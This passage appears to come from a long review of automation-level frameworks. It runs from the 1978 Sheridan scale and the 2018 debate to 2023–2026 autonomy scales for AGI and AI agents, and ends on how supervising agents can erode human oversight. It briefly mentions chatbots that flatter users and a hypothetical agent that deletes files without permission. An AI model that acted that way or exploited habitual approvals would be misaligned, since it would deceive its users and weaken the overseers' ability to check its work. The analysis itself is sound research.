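Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers. A mistake could have had very serious consequences, so a large team of engineers controlled the rovers closely and left some of their autonomous abilities unused. Whether this was too cautious depends on how serious the loss of a rover would have been, which the two dimensions leave out.

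Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a property of a machine, its task and its surroundings together. The same household thermostat that needs no help in a living room would fail outdoors in Antarctica. They list seven more reasons to distrust levels, including that levels lead designers to treat simultaneous activities as a sequence, and they endorse the Defense Science Board's advice to abandon levels.

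These objections do not apply to some scales. The 1978 scale ranks authority over a decision and does not measure capability, so its single dimension is not a fault. ALFUS levels apply to a particular mission and place, and SAE pairs each level with an operational design domain. The objections apply more to the Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels, which give an aircraft one number for many abilities.

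The problem in the top right cell of the table is harder for defenders of levels to answer. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that people must be able to understand and predict a highly capable machine in order to work with it. But in NASA's 2003 table, a computer that ranks options gives its reasons at levels 5 and 6 and withholds them at level 7. A designer who follows NASA's table therefore removes the explanation while giving the computer more freedom, although a machine could have both.

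### The 2018 debate

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the dispute. Kaber, who had developed ten levels with Endsley in the 1990s, wrote the opening paper. In it he acknowledged complaints that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome or address the right design question, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

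Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, proposed repairing levels by adding descriptions of how people respond to each one. Kaber used SAE's driving scale as an example. The description of each level would give the expected effects on the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal driving and when something went wrong. Kaber also proposed that people at Level 3 should do more, including monitoring the road and the system. This would redefine Level 3, since SAE lets the driver stop watching at that level.

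Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone could collect enough data for such descriptions. They quoted a 1985 warning by Harold Price that methods for allocating functions relied on large amounts of human performance data that did not exist and probably never would. Testing each of the four-stage model's 81 profiles at three degrees of reliability, with both novices and experts, would take 486 conditions, or 9,720 participants at 20 per condition, which supports their doubt. Researchers could test far fewer if results carried over from one profile to another, but whether they do is part of the dispute.

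Kaber argued for keeping levels because they were handy and researchers had nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model with poor predictions is not handy, and that keeping levels until a replacement appears discourages people from looking for one. They described a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling at which Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone present found levels useful. Nobody said yes, although the drilling engineers' technical section had been reviewing the idea for five or six meetings. The response at one workshop is weak evidence about engineering in general, but it does count against the claim that levels are handy.

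Another contributor, Christopher Miller, objected to cutting a continuum into steps. His earlier report, *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, described a level as a label for a range of fairly similar relationships between people and automation. According to Kaber, Miller's 2018 position was that the steps can reveal some causes of human performance but lose details that designers need. For example, one supervisor might tell a drone to search a valley, while another might tell it to search from the north, stay above 200 metres and report any smoke. If the drone plans and flies the search unaided in each case, both arrangements are at the same level, but the second supervisor has shaped the search much more. Miller wanted designers to consider how people and machines reach a shared understanding of a task and negotiate who does it.

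Experimenters have to compare particular machines, so they cannot avoid steps altogether. Putting machines at the same level leaves out nothing important if their effects on people differ little, but the more those effects differ, the more it leaves out.

Endsley defended levels as useful but incomplete. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum", in which the people overseeing automation become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over as the automation does more and becomes more reliable. *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, also by Endsley, treats the level as one design choice among several, along with what to automate, when to automate it, and the quality of the displays. This position is easier to defend than a claim that levels determine performance, but a designer who accepts it cannot predict an operator's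 awareness from the level alone.

Sheridan co-authored the original scale but was sceptical that function allocation could become a science. EE World Online quotes Sheridan's view that such a science "may be an unachievable objective", and that designing large systems would remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". Sheridan also wrote that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". That description fits the 1978 report better than the 2000 model, which included a design procedure.

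### Interdependence analysis on a small task

Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich proposed interdependence analysis as an alternative in the special issue. Before deciding who does what, designers who use it look for ways people and machines can help each other. IHMC, the Florida institute where the three worked, distinguishes required dependencies, in which one party cannot do the work without the other, from opportunistic ones, in which help is optional but useful (IHMC 2017).

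Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, had set out the method earlier. Suppose a hospital wants a robot to fetch boxes of medicine from a storeroom while a nurse follows on a tablet. The designers would work through five steps:

1. They divide the task into parts: finding the shelf, reading the label and taking the box.
2. They choose a performer and a supporter for each part. Here the robot performs and the nurse supports, and later they swap.
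3. They rate the performer. It may be able to do the part reliably, do it with some errors, contribute only with help, or not do it at all.
4. They rate the supporter, whose help may make the work faster, make it more reliable, be essential, or be impossible.
5. They turn each useful kind of help into a design requirement. The helper may need to observe what the other party is doing, predict what it will do next, or direct it.

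The results might look like this:

| Part | Robot as performer | Nurse as supporter | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the shelf | Reliable alone | Can save time if somebody has moved the stock | A way to tell the robot the new location |
| Read the label | Sometimes confuses similar names | Can catch mistakes | A picture of the label, shown before the robot takes the box |
| Take the box | Needs help if other boxes block the way | Must choose which box to move first | An alert, a view of the shelf and a way to point to a box |

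When the designers swap the roles, the nurse fetches the box and the robot checks its barcode. The hospital can then carry on when the robot gets stuck, and it has a second check when the nurse is in a hurry. A designer who only assigned label reading to the robot might have missed both benefits.

Two robots that ask for approval before taking a box are both at level 5 of the 1978 scale. Suppose one shows the nurse a picture of the label and the other shows only the name it has read. Each robot misreads 20 labels in 1,000 as the medicine the nurse asked for, and the nurse catches 18 of these mistakes with the picture and none without it. The first robot then brings 2 wrong boxes and the second brings 20, although both are at the same level.

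The method depends on the designers' ratings. If they wrongly rate the robot as reliable at reading labels, they may leave out the picture. The ratings also compare people with machines, as the Fitts list did, so they go out of date as machines improve. A table that needs three rows for a storeroom may need hundreds for a power station, and it doesn't give managers a single figure for comparing proposals.

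Kaber later suggested that designers use levels while choosing a concept, then interdependence analysis during detailed design and testing. This works if the early choices are easy to reverse. If the concept has no link between the robot and the nurse, designers may find in the later analysis that one could help the other, but only after that help has become too expensive to provide.

### High automation with high human control

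Shneiderman argues in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a single scale leads designers to believe that more automation must mean less human control. His alternative has a separate axis for each:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Cycling, playing the piano | Shneiderman's goal for complex and poorly understood tasks |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

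Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. An example of excessive automation is flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor and was not mentioned in the pilots' manual. An example of a safeguard against excessive human control is that a jet's reverse thrusters will not engage until a landing-gear sensor indicates that the aircraft is on the ground.

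Surgical robots, which Shneiderman cites for their precision, show that a system can be high on both axes, automation and human control. Suppose a surgeon's hand moves 10 millimetres, and the computer filters out the tremor and moves the instrument 2 millimetres. The procedure is more automated than ordinary surgery, and the surgeon has finer control of the cut.

But if the designers stop the instrument from crossing a boundary around an artery, the computer does more, and a surgeon with good reason to cut beyond the boundary cannot. Adding an override returns that authority to the surgeon and takes it from the computer, because only one of them can have the final say over a particular cut. The axes are independent when the computer takes over the means and the person keeps the decision, but not when both could make the same decision. The interlock on reverse thrusters works because it takes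 a choice away from the pilot.

The answer also depends on what "control" means. If it means achieving the intended result, the boundary may increase the surgeon's control, because the surgeon never wanted to cut the artery. "Automation" is similarly unclear in this scheme. A land mine explodes without human approval, which would put it at level 7 or above on the 1978 scale, yet Shneiderman classes it as low automation. His automation axis seems to measure a machine's sophistication at least as much as its independence from people.

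Shneiderman's claim that full autonomy was the goal of the older levels is less convincing. Sheridan and Verplank wanted people to keep the higher-level planning, and the 2000 model limited how far risky decisions should be automated. The surgical robot even fits the 1978 report's description of shared control, although only Shneiderman's scheme, and not the ten-level scale, has a place for it.

Shneiderman and Johnson both reject a single scale, but they disagree about what should replace it. Shneiderman objects to treating computers as teammates, whereas Johnson and Bradshaw want machines that can take part in teamwork. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, reports that the dispute continues, and favours AI systems that act as both tools and collaborators under human authority. The two sides may differ less in practice than in wording, since Bradshaw and colleagues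 also hold that only people can be responsible for the consequences, and both sides would have reason to show the nurse the label.

### Describing, predicting and prescribing

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas about what levels are for. Mary Cummings, an engineer who contributed to the special issue, thought levels were useful in design only for classifying systems, which is their least demanding use. But classification can help a design team if it gives engineers and users a common language.

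Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) used levels in this way in *Designing by Degree*. They gave names to NASA's eight levels and used them to design the supervision of uncrewed boats. Two naval experts tried designs based on levels 4 and 6 and did not clearly prefer one over the other in every situation. The team then combined the levels, and two more experts evaluated the result. The experts preferred different levels for different steps of a decision, and having levels helped them express this, though four people are too few to establish much.

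The names can also mislead. In the mode that van Tuijn and colleagues call "human-approved execution", a boat acts after the operator approves or after a countdown ends, so an operator who never looks at the screen counts as having approved. To test how well levels describe machines, researchers could have many analysts classify the same machines independently and measure how often they agree. They could then tell operators only a machine's level and ask whether it will wait for them before acting.

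Wickens and Endsley disagree with Jamieson and Skraaning over the stronger claim that levels can predict. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiments with nuclear operators did not find the expected losses. The criticism continued after the 2018 debate. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) write that models of function allocation may describe a system's design but do not show how it affects people's behaviour.

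Experimenters could settle much of this dispute by testing several designs at each level. If operators took 4, 9 and 14 seconds to recover with three designs at level 5, and 5, 10 and 15 seconds with three at level 6, the averages would differ by 1 second, while designs at the same level would differ by up to 10. The level would then predict very little about recovery time. It would predict much more if the times were 8, 9 and 10 seconds at one level and 18, 19 and 20 at the other. The strongest test would use experienced operators doing complex work, and the experimenters would write down their predictions beforehand.

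In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) argue that the driving levels fail at prescription, which means using levels to decide what to build or allow. They cite Sheridan's 2018 comment that the US driving categories were an example of levels that did not suit their context. They also apply Bainbridge's criticism of leftover tasks to Level 2, where the driver has to supervise the system and judge when to use it.

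Their main example is Walter Huang, who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla said the crash could have happened only if Huang was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga reply that designers could have foreseen such crashes, because decades of research had shown that people are poor at monitoring automation. This is a strong argument against relying on the driver's attention, but a weaker one against levels. SAE states that its levels impose no requirements, and a regulator could use the same levels to require every Level 2 car to check that its driver is watching. In practice, though, the levels had some legal force. Canellas and Haga note that Level 2 was the highest level many US states allowed without formal regulation.

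Researchers could test whether levels improve designs by giving the same problem to many design teams and randomly assigning each team to use levels, interdependence analysis or neither. Operators who did not know which method had produced each system would then use the systems in normal work and during failures. The researchers would also have to record how long each team took, since a method that prevents a few more errors may not be worth using if it doubles the design time.

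## Levels for AGI and for AI agents, 2023 to 2026

AI researchers began drawing up their own levels in 2023, while human-factors researchers were still arguing about whether levels help designers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT could write essays, summarise documents and generate code, so a scale designed for one job, such as driving, did not fit them. Some of the new scales rank AI systems by how well and how broadly they perform compared with people, and others by how the system and its user share planning, action and approval.

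### Two scales from Google DeepMind

A team at Google DeepMind proposed one scale of each kind. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They reviewed nine definitions of AGI and settled on six principles for defining it. A definition should concern what a system can do, whether or not it thinks as people do. It should cover both how well the system performs and how many kinds of task it can handle. Those tasks should include learning new skills but need not include physical work. The definition should depend on what the system could do if deployed, because the law might keep a capable system out of use. Tests should use tasks that people value in real life. Finally, a definition should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

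The first scale ranks performance separately for narrow systems, which do one task or a small set of tasks, and for general systems. The examples are from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People hired online to do small tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
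| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, detectors of abusive comments | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

These ratings are out of date because AI systems have advanced far beyond those of 2023. A 2025 update of the paper renames Level 4 "Exceptional".

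The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most tasks. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or define "most", except to say that the share is probably very high but below 100 per cent. If a system performs at the 95th percentile on six tasks out of ten and at the 60th on the other four, it is Expert if "most" means six tasks and Competent if it means nine. Evaluators who choose different tasks or thresholds can therefore follow the definitions and still assign the same system different levels.

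The performance scale ranks what a system can do, which may be more than people get from it in practice. Morris and colleagues put the image generator DALL-E 2 at Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. They thought it might be only Competent in ordinary use, since most users could not write prompts that produced its best pictures.

### How capability unlocks autonomy

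The performance scale does not specify who is in charge, so Morris and colleagues added six autonomy levels, each named after AI's role.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
| 1. AI as a Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts of it | Using a grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI |
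| 2. AI as a Consultant | AI has a substantial role, but only when a person invokes it | Summarising documents, generating code | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. AI as a Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. AI as an Expert | AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does subtasks | Scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Expert AGI |
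| 5. AI as an Agent | AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts by itself | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

A capability "unlocks" a level if people could successfully deploy and adopt AI at that level. This is a prediction about success. Designers and users still choose the level, and they may want less autonomy than the technology allows. Even if fully self-driving cars were everywhere, driving lessons and driving tests would still require cars without automation.

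General systems can unlock an autonomy level at a lower performance rank than narrow ones because their skills are uneven. An Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, so people can consult it on those. A narrow system has only one task and is likely to succeed as a consultant only once it is Expert at that task.

The autonomy levels mix two criteria, who starts the work and who leads it. Level 2 requires a person to invoke the AI, while at Level 4 the AI drives the interaction. The scale lists protein folding as an example of Level 4, but a biologist who submits a sequence and receives a predicted structure has invoked the AI, which fits Level 2.

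Level 5 also has a condition that Morris and colleagues explain only in the text. The AI must act in line with people's intentions without constant oversight, and must know when to consult them. The definition of autonomy therefore includes good judgment, so an AI that runs unsupervised but fails to consult people when it should does not fully meet it, even though it is just as independent.

### What Morris and colleagues took from older scales

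Morris and colleagues cite the SAE driving standard as a reason for having levels, because it allowed clear discussion of policy and progress on self-driving vehicles. In the abstract of the early version, they hoped that their framework would be useful in a similar way. The abstract of the 2024 conference paper omits that comparison.

Morris and colleagues took the idea of levels from SAE, but not the content. SAE's levels are based on who does the driving and where, and don't measure how well a car drives. They suggest that an SAE Level 5 car would probably be Superhuman, which is coincidentally also Level 5 on their scale, because the public might not accept a less safe one. But SAE only requires such a car to drive wherever a typically skilled person could, which is closer to Competent.

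Morris and colleagues distinguish their levels from the older automation scales. They call the work of Sheridan and others "computer-centric" because it frames automation as control that a designer gives up to a computer, whereas their own levels describe styles of interaction. They cite the four-stage model of 2000, a 2005 review by Sheridan and Parasuraman, and a 1978 conference paper by Sheridan, Verplank and Brooks. The conference paper is easy to confuse with the MIT report that contains the ten levels, because the titles are nearly the same.

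The term "computer-centric" is only partly fair to the 1978 table, which also describes what the human may still do, such as choose, approve or veto. But the table has no level for shared control, which the Collaborator level covers.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels rank the risk of an AI system and set precautions to match. They were inspired by biosafety levels, the standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, rather than by automation research.

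### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the user's role rather than the AI's. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Developers can therefore choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. With the same model and tools, they can require the user's approval before every step or not at all.

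To illustrate this, they imagine a user asking the same agent, at each of five levels, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level and user's role | How the agent handles the request | Control the user must have | Products rated in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1. Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports when asked | Managing the plan, and invoking or approving actions | Microsoft Copilot |
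| L2. Collaborator | Both plan, divide the work and edit a shared document | Taking over the agent's work and handing it back | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to explore | Giving detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| L4. Approver | The agent asks only for things like passwords, or for approval of consequential actions | Approving actions, and setting when the agent must ask | Devin, Manus |
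| L5. Observer | The agent writes the whole report without input | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it works in the background all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

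They object that earlier frameworks, including the one by Morris and colleagues, treat powerful capabilities as useful mainly at high levels of autonomy. They argue that a capable agent can be a better assistant at L1, and that a weak one can safely run by itself if its task is simple. The objection is slightly unfair, because Morris and colleagues recommend low autonomy for capable systems in some settings. But their table ties each level to a minimum capability, so it has no good place for a weak agent that runs alone.

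The user in this scheme may be another AI. If a patient asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user. An agent can therefore be at L1, the lowest level of autonomy, even when no person directs its actions.

The two sets of names are easy to confuse because both include "consultant", which means an AI advising a person at Level 2 of the DeepMind scale and a person advising an AI at L3 of the other. The top levels also differ, since DeepMind's Level 5 requires an AI to know when to consult people, but at L5 the user cannot contribute anything. An agent that works alone for a week and asks one well-judged question could therefore be at Level 5 on the DeepMind scale but no higher than L4 on the other.

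Feng and colleagues say they borrow from existing human-centred views of autonomy. They cite Morris and colleagues but not Sheridan, Parasuraman or SAE, so the connection to the older scales is indirect. Some of their levels still closely resemble those of the 1978 scale. The approver at L4 has much the same job as the human at level 5. The observer can consult an activity log, as at level 8, where the computer reports only if the human asks, but the emergency switch has no equivalent on the 1978 scale.

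### Certificates and assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The certifying body would then run its own tests. A certificate would apply to a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed.

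Such certificates could help engineers who combine agents from several companies. Agents that were all at L1 would all wait for instructions, while agents that were all at L5 might communicate so little that nobody could easily steer or correct the group.

Certificates could also improve safety tests that check only whether an AI can complete a dangerous task alone. An agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that can do so after a user clicks "approve", since clicking takes almost no effort. But such a test would flag only the first agent.

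Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a user approves or rejects its actions in the next round. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice, and the help increases each round until the agent reaches the threshold. The evaluators assign a level based on the least help the agent needed to reach it.

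An agent's level depends on the threshold. Suppose an agent completes 60 per cent of the tasks alone, 75 per cent with approvals, and 92 per cent with both approvals and advice. It is at L3 if the threshold is 90 per cent and at L4 if the threshold is 70 per cent.

A more serious problem is that this procedure measures how much help an agent needs, whereas a certificate has to limit what the agent does without asking. An incompetent agent that deletes files without permission would fail the first round and might receive a low autonomy level. Improving the model could also raise the level even if the developer changed no approval settings, which conflicts with the idea that autonomy is a design choice. A better test for a certificate would count the consequential actions the agent takes without permission. Feng and colleagues present their evaluation proposals as early ideas and report no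 trial of either the certificates or the evaluation.

### Scales for tasks, programs and progress

Several other groups drew up scales for AI agents, but the scales did not all rank the same thing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) openly adapt SAE's levels and call the person or group that directs an agent its principal.

| Level | What the agent does | What the principal does |
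|---|---|---|
| A.0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Controls everything |
| A.1 | Carries out a single automated task | Directly oversees the other tasks |
| A.2 | Carries out a range of tasks | Stays engaged and ready to take control |
| A.3 | Carries out most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | Carries out all tasks in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight when those circumstances do not hold |
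| A.5 | Carries out all tasks | Nothing |

The adaptation keeps humans responsible at a higher level than SAE's scale does. SAE's Level 4 car has to make itself safe without human help when it can no longer drive. At A.4, the principal still has a duty when the agent leaves its normal circumstances, as the driver does at SAE's Level 3. Someone who assumed that A.4 matched SAE's Level 4 would plan for too little human oversight.

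This scheme rates agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy depends on both how much an agent can change and where it acts. For example, an agent with limited powers over physical objects is rated E.3, and so is one with moderate powers that can act only through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless developers tightly contain the agent, limit what it can do, and reliably align it with people's aims.

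Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, rank agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they adapt a scale that Roucher and colleagues published in 2024. It has five levels:

1. The model produces text that does not affect what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between two paths that a programmer wrote.
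3. The model chooses which function to run and what information to give it.
4. The model decides what to do next and when to stop.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that the risks to people increase as users give up control, and that nobody should build agents at the fifth and highest level of its scale. A programmer can largely work out an agent's level from its structure, but the scale does not consider whether a person must approve the agent's actions. A program that repeatedly chooses products and buys them without asking is at the fourth level. One that writes code and waits for a person to approve each run seems to belong at the fifth, although its user has more control.

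Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, also assess agents by inspecting their code, but they include human oversight in the assessment. Reading the code is cheaper than testing an agent and cannot cause harm. Three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents, as low, middle or high on five attributes: what the application can do, where it runs, how freely its component agents interact, whether it consults a person, and how well people can observe it. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code, and seven never consulted the user, which counts as a high score on that attribute.

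The study tested whether analysts using the same categories reach the same answers, which few of the other groups have done. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for whether the application consults a person, but only 0.30 for what the application can do. Developers can add their own tools, which makes an application's full range of actions hard to identify from the code. The kappa values are rough because they come from only ten applications.

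Reading the code also leaves open how approval requirements affect an agent's autonomy. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks approval for every mouse click, and suggest that the answer depends on which actions need approval.

The Human Agency Scale, which Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2025, rates tasks in people's jobs. Higher levels mean more human involvement, the reverse of most autonomy scales. At H1 the AI does the task alone, at H3 the AI and the worker are equal partners, and at H5 the task depends on continuous human involvement. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much involvement they wanted.

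OpenAI's five stages rank progress in capability. Bloomberg reported them in July 2024 as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. An AI that can do the work of a whole organisation is at the top stage whether people approve all of its decisions or none.

### Capability and permission on separate scales

In 2026, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil proposed separate scales for what an agent is able to do and what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* compares an agent to an employee who can do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval.

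| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives results when called | Does one limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons and helps people decide | Gives advice, and people carry out all actions |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that people define | Acts under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or another safeguard |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
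| 5 | Runs and adapts a whole operation | Acts alone within policies that people authorised in advance |

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission it can have. They then consider the risk and choose a lower permission if necessary. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use at the company. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and carry out the work from a general goal (C4), but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 but may only give advice (A2), because a wrong choice of equipment is irreversible after installation in a well. These cases show that reviewers can apply the method, but not that it prevents accidents,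 because Zheng and colleagues report no results for the same systems with other permissions.

The method resembles NASA's 2003 method, which used the lower of two limits for each function. Zheng and colleagues do not cite NASA's work, but they cite SAE and the 1978 MIT report, and recommend the report to organisations that want to refine the levels.

The rule that capability limits permission works less well for simple safety devices, such as the automatic triggers that shut down nuclear reactors. A device that only recognises a dangerous reading would be at C1, and the rule would limit it to A1, where it could act only when a person called on it. Zheng and colleagues might exclude such a device because they designed their scales for AI agents, but their C1 level includes simple pattern-recognition models.

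Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, separate an agent's autonomy from the harm it could do. They use the five user roles of Feng and colleagues and also score each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including which actions it may take, which systems it can reach and whether people can undo its actions. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at L5. Handling regulated data can therefore make even an L1 agent high-risk.

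The method also calculates an average score, but under the published rules the average never changes the result. An agent that scores 1 on everything always has a low average. One score of 2 is enough to make an agent medium-risk, and one score of 3 makes it high-risk.

### Which scales cite which

The documents show several direct links to the older scales and some indirect ones.

| Scale | Recorded links |
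|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Cite SAE as a model for having levels, and depart from Sheridan's work and the 2000 model |
| Cihon and colleagues | Name SAE as an inspiration, and cite NIST's work on unmanned systems |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Adapt SAE's levels, and also cite a 2016 work by Vagia and colleagues |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Adapt the 2024 scale by Roucher and colleagues |
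| Feng and colleagues | Build on Morris and colleagues, and cite Cihon and colleagues on code inspection |
| Zheng and colleagues | Cite SAE, the 1978 report and the five user roles |
| Liu and colleagues | Adopt the five user roles, and cite the 1978 scale, the 2000 model, SAE and Morris and colleagues |

Cihon and colleagues cite NIST's ALFUS framework only as background. Their attributes, like the ALFUS axes, separate an agent's surroundings from human oversight, but they do not say that they took the attributes from ALFUS.

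Liu and colleagues place the 1978 scale, the 2000 model, SAE's levels and the DeepMind scale in a single history. The order is correct, but it does not mean that each scale came from the one before, and SAE's documents do not show that its levels came from the 2000 model. In the written record, SAE is the most common source for the AI scales, while the work of Sheridan and Parasuraman appears more often as background or as an approach to depart from.

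### One coding agent on four scales

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent searches the code and the error logs, finds the cause, chooses a fix, edits a separate copy of the code and runs tests, all without asking. It keeps a record of its work that the developer can read. Before the new code goes live, the agent asks the developer to approve it. The developer can also stop the agent or edit the files at any time.

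| Scale | Rating | Reason | What the rating leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 scale | Level 8 for the edits, level 5 for going live | The agent edits without asking and reports only in the log, but needs approval for the release | How it finds the fault, and whether the developer can interrupt it |
| 2000 model | High for acquiring and analysing information and for implementing the action; mixed for the decision | The agent chooses the repair alone but only recommends the release | Whether it explains its reasons, and how often it goes back to an earlier stage |
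| DeepMind autonomy scale | Level 4 or Level 2 | The agent leads the work, but only after the developer invokes it | Which actions need approval |
| Five user roles | L4 or L2 | The agent asks only for approval, but the developer can take over at any time | How capable the agent is, and how much harm a mistake could do |

The two ratings on the 1978 scale are compatible because they describe different decisions, but the ratings on the other scales are ambiguous. On the DeepMind scale, the rating depends on whether leading the work matters more than starting it, and the paper's example of a code-generating model is at Level 2. On the scale of user roles, the agent's requests suggest L4, while the developer's freedom to edit its work is characteristic of L2. Because these two scales define level 4 differently, two reviewers could both place the agent at "level 4" and mean different things.

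Mitchell and colleagues would probably rate this agent as fully autonomous, because it writes and runs code. They describe such agents as going beyond "predefined constraints", but a developer might reply that the separate copy of the code is one. Neither the table nor this reply much reflects the approval before release. Zheng and colleagues put advanced coding agents at C4, and this agent's permission would be A3 because it needs approval for its most important action.

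If the developer lets the agent release its repairs without approval, the release moves from level 5 to level 7 or above on the 1978 scale, and automation of the decision stage in the 2000 model becomes high throughout. On the DeepMind scale, the agent moves closer to Level 5. On the scale of user roles, it may stay at L4, because it still asks for a password when it gets stuck and L5 allows no such requests. The user-role rating would then not reflect the change that matters most to the shop's customers.

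The permission scale might miss it too. Zheng and colleagues count changes that a coding agent saves to a code archive as reversible, and A3 allows reversible actions without approval. But restoring the old code would not refund customers the new code had overcharged.

A better model changes these ratings even less. If the agent's faulty repairs fell from one in 20 to one in 200, the shop's system would be much safer, but its ratings on all four scales in the table would stay the same. A worse model wouldn't change the ratings either, so a low autonomy level is not a sign of reliability.

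The size of each approval also matters. If a repair contains 40 edits, the agent makes 40 changes at level 8 and then asks for approval once at level 5. Splitting the repair into ten parts would give the developer ten decisions, each about a smaller piece of code. Both arrangements would get the same ratings on all four scales, none of which records whether the developer reads the code before approving it.

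## Whether the findings hold for people supervising AI agents

A developer may approve a coding agent's fix without reading it. Older experiments measured how well pilots, controllers and students caught a machine's mistakes. Most of the direct evidence about people who supervise AI agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight needs. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. The overseer, who is usually also a user trying to get a job done, starts to approve them by habit. Because the agent does the work, the overseer also gets less practice, loses track of the details and becomes a worse judge of the next plan.

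Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment of their own. They combine older research with recent evidence:

| Claim | Older research they cite | Recent evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| People who only monitor lose awareness | Bainbridge's 1983 paper, and the 1995 experiment with a failed expert system | Interviews with developers, and personal accounts of overseeing agents |
| Skills fade when a machine does the work | Bainbridge again | A study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies, and brain recordings of people writing essays with ChatGPT |
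| People approve without thinking | Work on automation bias and on bored supervisors of unmanned vehicles | Companies' accounts of users clicking through requests, and the same interviews |
| Careless approvals produce worse agents | None | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users |

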